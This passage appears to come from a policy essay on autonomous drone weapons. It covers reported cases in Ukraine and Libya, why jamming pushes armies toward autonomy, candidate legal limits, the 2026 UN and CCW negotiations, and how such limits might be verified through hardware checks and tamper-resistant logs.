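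This kind of guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to research by the think tank CSIS summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. People had programmed the drone to fly to the station. At the very end of the flight, its software, which had learned to recognise propane tanks, apparently chose the exact point to hit within the station.

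The drone never reached the fuel tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it, close to people sheltering there. The deaths therefore aren't evidence that software mistook people for a target. A pilot with a video link might have steered past the building or turned away after seeing the people, but one willing to blow up fuel tanks in a city might also have carried on.

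Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. This is true of the tanks, but the operators also chose this particular station. If it served only ordinary drivers, it was not a military objective, and the attack was unlawful regardless of what the software picked out. As with the school in Minab, the worst mistake or crime may have been a person's choice of where to send the weapon.

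There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and the drones had cameras but no antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators could read the recognition software because it was unencrypted. However, the Times's reporters photographed the remains of two other drones, not of the one that killed the three people. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them. The code also shows only what the drone was programmed to look for, not what its camera saw in the last few seconds.

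### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about an attack in which software had chosen which soldiers to kill (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control*, ten small drones flew several kilometres to an area that people had designated, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", and found their own targets. At least two Russian soldiers died.

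People chose the area and time, and the drones selected whom or what to hit. The search was probably short, because a small quadcopter's battery rarely lasts much more than half an hour and the flight out would have used some of it. If the account is right, this was the field swarm from the earlier comparison, used against people.

The evidence is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes mainly from what a man who makes drones said at a press event about two years after the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the attack as unconfirmed and dates it to around mid-2024. SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit the summer of 2023 better. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their targets at all. If each drone flew to a preset point and exploded, the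 attack was closer to an artillery barrage.

Kokhanovskyy called it a one-time test. The army may have thought the drones went too far, or the drones may not have worked well enough to use again.

### Hornet, V2U and Kargu-2

Ukraine's Hornet drones search a much wider area. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs the drones onto Russian military targets as they find them. Recent attacks hit supply vehicles on routes linking Russia with Crimea and the rest of occupied southern Ukraine, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026).

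Brown's description leaves open whether a person approves each strike. If so, Hornet is a loitering munition with good recognition software. Otherwise, it is like Harpy but with a looser target profile, because military lorries resemble civilian ones.

Russia seems to have built its V2U drone to search without an operator. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had identified a Russian drone, apparently this one, with equipment for finding and selecting targets by itself. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk that October, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. McAuliffe writes that versions recovered late in 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator. Whoever launched such a drone could choose its route and types of target beforehand, but not the specific object it hit.

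It is much less clear which targets the V2U has actually chosen. None of these accounts identifies anyone it killed or gives the length of its search. Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone could do, but it can't establish which mode the drone was in or why it dived where it did.

Wreckage can also mislead. In March 2026 a drone with coloured circles like those on V2Us crashed near Independence Square in Kyiv, and some analysts suggested that Russia had sent an AI swarm. According to Geekweek's *Tajemniczy incydent w centrum Kijowa. Czy Rosja ma roje dronów AI?*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on drones, thought Russia had probably dropped the parts from a larger drone to frighten people.

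The oldest and most disputed case comes from Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating fighters there with drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had chosen its own target in this attack, though many journalists took the report to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer has said that an operator has to give the order to attack. The public evidence does not show whether an operator did so in Libya. The case belongs with the Ukrainian tank strike if one did, and with the V2U if not.

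### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A pilot who flies a drone by radio needs to receive its video and send it commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Jamming usually works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammers protecting its target and far from its pilot, and may be so low that hills block the signal too. Software that keeps the drone aimed at a target the pilot has already chosen solves this problem. The pilot's information is only seconds old when the link fails, so the machine has very little left to decide.

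Jamming is a weaker argument for open-ended search, because in such a search no one has chosen a target before the link fails. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, better explains why an army would want open-ended search. Without a satellite network or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can attack only places whose coordinates someone already knows. If it can recognise targets by itself, it can also hunt for moving ones. This is a real military advantage, but it comes from attacking things that nobody has found yet, and an army would want it even without jamming.

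Some ways to resist jamming keep a person in charge. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, reported that Russian developers were fitting cheaper drones with fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's signals without radio. The cable can snag, and it limits the drone's range. A drone can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images and still attack only the building its operator chose. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that the operator of an interceptor drone selects the incoming drone and gives the order, and the software can then complete the interception.

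Armies are strongly tempted to remove the operator's confirmation because doing so costs almost nothing. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that existing hardware and software can already work without it. They add that even an error rate of 25 per cent would hardly matter to an army with enough cheap drones. Horowitz thinks armed forces have a strong incentive to make their weapons accurate, but an attacker loses only a cheap drone when it hits the wrong thing.

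### Ukrainian and Russian rules

Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception", according to McAuliffe. But in July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine had attacked occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Nobody could have verified the drone's choice of target during flight. Fedorov said Ukraine had not mass-produced it, and Meduza reported no known deaths from these strikes.

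The Ukrainian rule therefore seems to have held in normal practice but not in trials. That is some evidence that an army fighting for its country's survival can keep people choosing most of its targets. But the rule may have held partly because Ukrainian engineers could not yet build weapons that would break it, and to that extent it has not really been tested. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* described interceptors that would find and attack Russian drones automatically, but Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said that such a system did not exist yet.

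Russian officials describe human control more loosely. They emphasise the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon, or to restrict its types of target, and do not insist that a person verify each target. Even this standard is hard to meet with a drone that has no antenna, because no one can change its instructions or switch it off after launch. The only control left is the restrictions someone loaded beforehand, and outsiders usually learn about those only if the drone fails to explode.

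### Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in daylight, nearly all at Kyiv, according to Ukrainian air force figures in UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). The attacks on the capital that day killed ten people and injured more than 50. A strike on a shopping centre the next day killed five more, according to UA.News' *Russian Geran-5 drones may disappear from radar by changing their flight altitude* (2026).

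Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* that Kyiv's jammers were blocking both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were falling back on their own guidance and striking "at random". *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, cites Beskrestnov as saying that a jammed drone's standard program is to keep looking for a target for as long as it has fuel, while another program has it strike anywhere.

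If Beskrestnov is right, jamming turned a weapon aimed at a particular target into one that searched a city of millions. It was still not quite a roaming weapon, because a jet-powered drone runs out of fuel within hours and can strike only once. But the people who launched it no longer controlled what it hit. Russia could have programmed the drone to turn back towards open country or disarm itself if it got lost, but evidently preferred that it still hit something.

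This case also complicates the argument that jamming justifies autonomy. In the November 2025 strike, the software kept to a target that a person had chosen, whereas over Kyiv it apparently substituted whatever target it could find.

Beskrestnov works for the government under attack, and he seems to have judged partly from where the drones came down. Ukrainian defences shot down many of them, and some of these crashed in the city. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives a more mixed picture in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. He says that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones are fully autonomous, while others combine remote and automatic control. He adds that the recognition software produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without a person involved.

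Analysts disagree about why Russia attacked in daylight, when drones are easier to shoot down. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities to calibrate the drones' optical guidance and learning the results from videos residents post. Lee gives more weight to Moscow's growing willingness to risk killing foreign diplomats. Both explanations could be right. No one outside Russia can say how many of the deaths in Kyiv, if any, resulted from a choice made by software.

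### How common these weapons are

Eleven days before the Kyiv attack, activists at the UN conference in Geneva said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed, the Associated Press reported.

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. On many of them, the AI would only have helped with navigation or the last stretch of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. McAuliffe found no reliable estimates for 2026, but reports suggested that drones with any of these functions were still a small percentage of the millions both sides had used.

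The latest evidence suggests this is changing, at least on the Russian side. The Financial Times reported in early December that Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically. Lee says Russia's 50th drone brigade has used AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia, and he expects Russia to build more long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI in them.

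It is easy to read too much into reports of "AI drones", because the term can mean drones that navigate by camera, lock on to a target a person has marked, or pick the target themselves. In late September 2026 a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* cites the strike as an example of Russia's new generation of drones, some of which can recognise and track objects, but a person may well have picked the locomotive. Yurii Cherevashchenko, a Ukrainian air force colonel, said in the same article that it was hard to assess how much Russia used AI.

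By early December 2026, Russia had probably moved beyond isolated tests to repeated attacks on at least two cities with drones that chose some of their own targets. But 35 drones in a day is very few in a war that has used millions, and not all of the 35 chose targets. The activists' description from November is still accurate, but may not be for long.

### Missing error rates

Neither army has published the data needed to compare these weapons with human operators. Researchers would need to know how many of the weapons each side launched, what each one attacked and what it was supposed to attack, along with the same information about piloted drones over similar ground.

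The known cases cannot replace these figures. They became known because civilians died, a manufacturer talked to a journalist, or a drone failed to explode and left its computer behind. A drone that correctly destroys a tank or runs out of fuel over a forest attracts little attention. Mistaken strikes far behind the front may also go unrecorded, so the known cases could make the software look either worse or better than it is. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike.

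Errors are also hard to identify. If a drone hits a shopping centre, its software may have mistaken the building for something else, or a person may have chosen to attack it. The damage looks the same in both cases.

Even if all ten drones in the Bakhmut test had hit soldiers who were lawful targets, the result would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 26 per cent. Lee gives no number for the "many false positives", and the 25 per cent figure in the Molfar study is hypothetical.

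Total civilian deaths are no better guide. UN monitors counted 372 civilians killed in Ukrainian-held territory in October 2026, twice as many as in October 2025, but missiles, glide bombs and piloted drones are also killing people there. The war therefore neither supports nor refutes Heller's prediction that machines will eventually obey the law better than soldiers. The best comparison with human pilots is still the one from CSIS, which measures how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already chosen.

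## Where a legal line could be drawn and how it could be checked

Neither army in Ukraine is likely to publish error rates soon, so governments that want a legal limit will have to write it without them. A list of forbidden models would not work, because manufacturers could build new ones. Most proposals therefore use criteria a lawyer can describe in advance, such as who picks the target or how long the weapon may search.

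### Six candidate lines

Six options for a legal line come up repeatedly, including drawing no new line. The table applies each one strictly to the six weapons compared earlier. For this comparison, Phalanx is in automatic mode on a warship at sea, and the roaming weapon is looking for military vehicles.

| Line | Locked-on drone | Radar-homing missile | Phalanx | Harpy | Field swarm | Roaming weapon |
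|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks each target | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A person picks a target type within set time and area | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the limits | Forbidden, because "anything" is not a type | Forbidden, unless the limits are very loose |
| No autonomous weapon targets people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
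| A person can always intervene | Forbidden if the link can drop | Forbidden | Allowed | Original version forbidden | Depends on the link | Allowed with a reliable link |
| Effects must be foreseeable | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed | Depends on what the crew knows | Depends on what the commander knows | Forbidden in practice |
| No new line | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Left to each government | Left to each government | Left to each government |

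A rule requiring a person to pick each target would ban roaming weapons completely. It would also stop a warship from using automatic mode against missiles seconds from hitting it, though states could exempt defensive guns. A more serious weakness is that the rule would permit a drone to fly over a region for weeks, send its operator a picture of each vehicle it found, and attack whenever the operator clicked to approve, even if the operator hardly looked at the pictures.

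A limit on target type, time and area would allow Phalanx and might allow Harpy, depending on the numbers chosen. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so a two-hour limit would rule out a full flight. The limits would also have to cover the whole operation. A commander who renews a one-hour permission 720 times has run a 30-day search, unless someone reassesses the area before each renewal. A commander who launches 1,000 drones, each confined to its own square kilometre for an hour, has searched 1,000 km². At the invented rates used earlier, that launch would make five wrongful strikes on average, or 0.005 per drone.

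A ban on targeting people would prohibit the field swarm but allow the roaming weapon, whose targets, tanks and lorries, are objects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell supports such a ban because of how many people autonomous weapons could kill, a reason unrelated to dignity. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the record of a House of Lords hearing, he pointed out that one person can launch as many of these weapons as they can afford. He imagined small armed drones costing as little as a landmine, about £6, and tens of thousands or even millions of them being as lethal as a hydrogen bomb. Their owner could select victims by age, gender or ethnicity.

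The price is a guess, and nobody has shown that so many drones would get past a defence. But this danger comes from the number of drones and doesn't require a long search, so a time limit would do little to reduce it. Russell thinks different arguments apply to submarines and fighter aircraft.

A ban on targeting people needs a second rule. A weapon that homes in on a particular mobile phone or on motorcycles is aimed at an object, although everyone involved knows it will kill the owner or rider. The ICRC's other proposal, to allow only targets that are military by nature, would rule out such targets.

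A rule that a person must always be able to intervene would ban ordinary missiles but allow a roaming weapon with a good satellite link. States could exempt the missile and the locked-on drone by limiting the rule to weapons that select their own targets. The roaming weapon would still be legal, even if its operator were watching forty others. The rule also has a military drawback, because any enemy with a good jammer could stop a weapon that must stop when its link fails.

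A line based on foreseeability comes closest to addressing what people object to in a roaming weapon, but it is also the vaguest. Two honest governments could apply it to Harpy and reach opposite answers. States could make it more precise by requiring a procedure, such as surveying the area within a fixed number of hours before launch and recording anything there, other than the intended target, that could trigger the weapon.

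Drawing no new line costs armed forces no useful weapon, but each government would decide for itself whether existing law permits a roaming one.

Several legal limits work better together than any one alone. If autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only within time and area limits that applied to the whole operation, Phalanx would be legal, Harpy might be, and the field swarm and the roaming weapon would not. States would still have to agree on the maximum time and area.

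### Definitions that no weapon meets

All of these lines fail if the definition of an autonomous weapon is too narrow. Russell told the Lords that Britain's was. The government had said it had no intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention, yet it opposed a treaty to ban them. He could make sense of this only through Britain's definitions, under which a machine was "autonomous" only if it could accept "higher-level intent", while one that followed identifiable rules was "automated".

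By that definition, all six weapons in the table are merely automated. Even the roaming weapon follows rules, because it compares what it detects with stored profiles and strikes when the match is close enough. Britain could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon that existed. Russell called this defining "the empty set". He also quoted Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, who wrote in 2016 that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define".

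A definition that is too wide does less damage than an empty one, because a treaty can exempt Phalanx afterwards, but adding conditions to an empty definition cannot make it cover any weapons. Russell's account of what lay behind the British position was an inference, and he described Britain as a good-faith participant in the talks. In September 2026 Britain joined the consensus on a much wider description.

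### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group had been working towards that description for three years. Under its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system still counted as an autonomous weapon if an operator had set its target parameters. Without that provision, a government could argue that an officer who entered "tanks" before launch had intervened, and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous.

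The final description depends on what a system "is capable of", in the words of the United Nations transcript. Phalanx therefore counts even while its crew is approving each shot, because it also has an automatic mode. It is less clear whether a drone counts if it waits for approval today but could attack without it after a software update. A broad reading of "capable" might cover almost every drone with a camera and a computer.

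The description only defines which weapons the rest of the report covers. The chair presented the report the following week and listed a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, along with measures on risk and accountability. According to the United Nations transcript, Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could cover a commander who sets limits before launch and then has no contact with the weapon.

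Türkiye read it in roughly that way. It stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It added that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. The statement does not limit how wide those parameters may be, so a government that shared Türkiye's view could authorise a month-long search of a province and argue that it had kept control.

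The requirement closest to a foreseeability rule is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair had softened this requirement on 3 September, in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood". As worded, an army could satisfy this if a well-informed engineer would have understood the weapon, whether or not the commander did.

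Human Rights Watch reported that in its last week the group dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final text also refers only to international humanitarian law, instead of all international law as before. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The chair had already deleted one paragraph because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing.

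France listed further gaps: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and accountability in practice. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications. These reviews matter a great deal for weapons whose makers may update the software every few weeks.

Before the session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to add its ban on targeting people and its rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions neither, and it gives no numerical limit on how long or over how large an area a weapon may operate. Governments agreed on which weapons they were discussing and on some of the wording about foreseeability, but otherwise stayed close to the table's option of drawing no new line.

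### The votes of October and November

Support for going further is wide. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee approved the resolution, which the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, the full Assembly adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These resolutions are not binding.

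The CCW has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority but far short of consensus. By the Review Conference in November, around 100 states favoured binding rules, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not resolve any of the questions the experts had left open. South Africa also wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if governments only meant to repeat the old discussions.

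Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It accepts human control as an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also thinks these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Its position is consistent, but it would let a government approve a roaming weapon and count that approval as human control.

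The American position is less negative. The United States praised the new description and the paragraphs on judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply existing law to these weapons. Such exchanges could be useful, particularly if they included how long and how widely each army lets its weapons search, but they would not oblige anyone to stop.

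Israel, which makes Harpy, has long argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomous weapons could help armed forces comply with it. In November, Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing the proposed route to binding rules.

The conference settled on the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives the word as "elaborate". The experts are also to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, A News reported. Any party can block the recommendation in 2028.

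Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage allies and suppliers, but it would not bind the armed forces most able to build a roaming weapon.

### Time limits in the law of mines

States have set time limits on weapons before. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines drifted into shipping lanes, and a Chinese delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that five or six hundred Chinese civilians had died. The conference adopted a convention on contact mines, whose first article forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once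 they have missed.

This is very close to a rule for a drone that loses its radio link, because the hour begins when control ends. But the one-hour limit does not suit fast drones. A mine drifting at two knots covers less than four kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 500 km/h could cross a small country. The limit for a fast drone would have to be a few minutes or be combined with a limit on distance. A drone already locked on to a target would need only seconds.

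The convention also had large gaps. For mines that stayed anchored, states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. A state that did not yet have mines of the required design had to convert its stock as soon as possible, with no deadline. The convention applied only if every state in the war was a party. A drafter today could copy the first article but should probably avoid the rest.

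The CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996 is more exact. Its 30-day rule for scattered anti-personnel mines allows one in ten to fail. Each of these mines must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000, up to 1,000 may be live after a month and up to ten after four months. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand must meet the same standard, unless the army fences, marks and guards the area to keep civilians out. The duty applies to scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible".

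The protocol shows that diplomats can agree on a time limit, a tolerated failure rate and an exception for supervised areas in one treaty. A rule for autonomous weapons could have the same three parts. But thirty days would be far too long for a weapon that moves, and a time limit on a mine restricts only how long it waits, not how many places it can reach.

### Why software is hard to inspect

A supervised drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine. An engineer who has removed the step requiring a person's approval can restore it before inspectors visit. When the Lords asked Russell about this, he agreed that it would be "really difficult" to stop an army from reprogramming its weapons after inspectors left.

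Governments also have a legitimate reason to keep their code secret. Russell explained that someone who knew how a weapon recognised tanks could print a pattern on a tank that made the weapon classify it as an ostrich, or print patterns on lampposts that made the weapon attack them as tanks. Even a law-abiding army would refuse to let a rival's inspectors read such code. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

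Inspectors could test the weapon without reading its code. They might put a dummy tank in a field, jam the radio link and see whether the drone attacks. An attack would prove that the drone can act alone, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it can't. The drone's software could detect the test and prevent an attack, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

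Some of the lines in the table are easier for an outsider to check than others. Fuel, battery size, the number of munitions and the presence of a radio receiver are all visible in the hardware, and often in the wreckage. It is almost impossible to tell from outside whether a person picked the target. To judge whether a commander could foresee the effects, an investigator would need to know what the commander had been told.

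### Limits built into the hardware

Russell would also regulate the design of piloted weapons. He would require an air gap, a physical separation between the onboard computer and the circuits that release a grenade or launch a missile, so that a software change could not fire the weapon. This would work fairly well for a drone that drops grenades, but much less well for one that attacks by flying into its target, because a computer that controls the steering can carry out the attack. Cutting the computer off from the steering would disable the guidance that lets a locked-on drone finish an attack after jamming.

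A timer on the warhead might get round this problem. The operator would arm the warhead by radio after marking the target, and a simple circuit that the drone's software can't control would disarm it after, say, a minute. A drone already locked on to its target could finish its attack, but one searching alone would soon be unable to detonate its warhead. Inspectors could take a few drones from a production line and check the circuit. An army could still rewire its drones, but rewiring 100,000 of them takes far longer than sending a software update and leaves evidence.

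Russell also suggested comparing the number of piloted weapons with the number of piloting stations, since a factory that makes far more drones than anyone could fly is probably making autonomous ones. This comparison works best for reusable drones. If a pilot uses up ten disposable drones a day, one station uses 3,650 a year, and about 550 stations could use all of the roughly two million drones that Ukraine produced in 2024. An army with that few stations could therefore claim that a large force of autonomous drones was piloted.

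Limits on fuel or battery life are easier to check. An inspector can measure a tank or a battery, an investigator can sometimes do the same from the remains, and a software change can't add fuel. But armed forces have good reasons to want long flights under human control, and a limit strict enough to prevent a roaming search would also rule out a drone that circles until its operator is sure. Such a limit could also miss a drone that lands beside a road and waits with its motors off, since it may stay active for days on a small battery.

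Russell argues more broadly that a treaty should target mass production and accept that the software will spread. States could adapt the system that keeps civilian chemicals out of chemical weapons, under which inspectors visit factories and companies declare what they make. He doubted that a group such as Islamic State could secretly build a factory for millions of drones. Small groups could convert civilian drones, but he thought they would gain little from autonomy while human pilots were more effective. Since he said this in June 2023, software that finishes an attack after jamming has raised hit rates in Ukraine several times over, so even a small group may now have a reason to use it. His point about factories still holds, although a factory making millions of legal piloted drones would make it easier to hide one making illegal drones.

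### Logs and inquiries after strikes

A state might be able to prove afterwards that its weapons were supervised, even if it could not prove this beforehand. A tamper-resistant log would record what the sensors detected, which target profile the weapon was using, what the operator did, and when. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone altered an entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

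The army could also give a neutral body a hash of the software and mission limits before launch. The hash would not reveal the code. If a strike went wrong, the army would have to produce files that matched the hash, so it could not claim afterward that it had set a narrower search area.

A small attack drone usually destroys its recorder, and jamming may stop it from sending the record home. The log lodged before launch would survive, but it would show only what the commander authorised, not what the camera recorded. A dishonest army could also enter false information in the log from the start, such as an operator's approval that a program had generated. Logs are therefore much better for helping an honest army investigate its own mistakes than for catching a dishonest one. The September report left out even the word "traceability".

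Outside investigators mostly have to work from wreckage and public claims. They learned a lot about the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia from missing antennas and unencrypted code, but Russia can encrypt the code in the next batch. Adverts can also provide evidence. Russell told the Lords that Türkiye's ambassador had accused others of slander for saying that the Kargu was ever autonomous. Russell had kept archived copies of the adverts, which stated that it was capable of autonomous hits on human targets. These prove what the seller claimed the drone could do, but not what any Kargu did in Libya.

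An inquiry cannot go further without the launch records, and the state that holds them can refuse to release them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions set up the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate serious violations, but the Commission needs the consent of the states involved. Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019. The Patriot accidents of 2003 were easier to examine because the country that fired and the countries that lost aircraft were allies.

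A treaty could shift the burden of proof to the weapon's owner. If an autonomous weapon hit civilians and its owner produced no record of the search area, time limit and target profile, the other parties could presume that the owner had broken the rules and demand compensation. Armies that followed the rules would then have a reason to keep good logs, and nobody would have to hand over source code before a war. But the other parties would first have to establish whose weapon it was and that it had chosen the target itself, and the owner would have a strong reason to deny both after a strike on a city.
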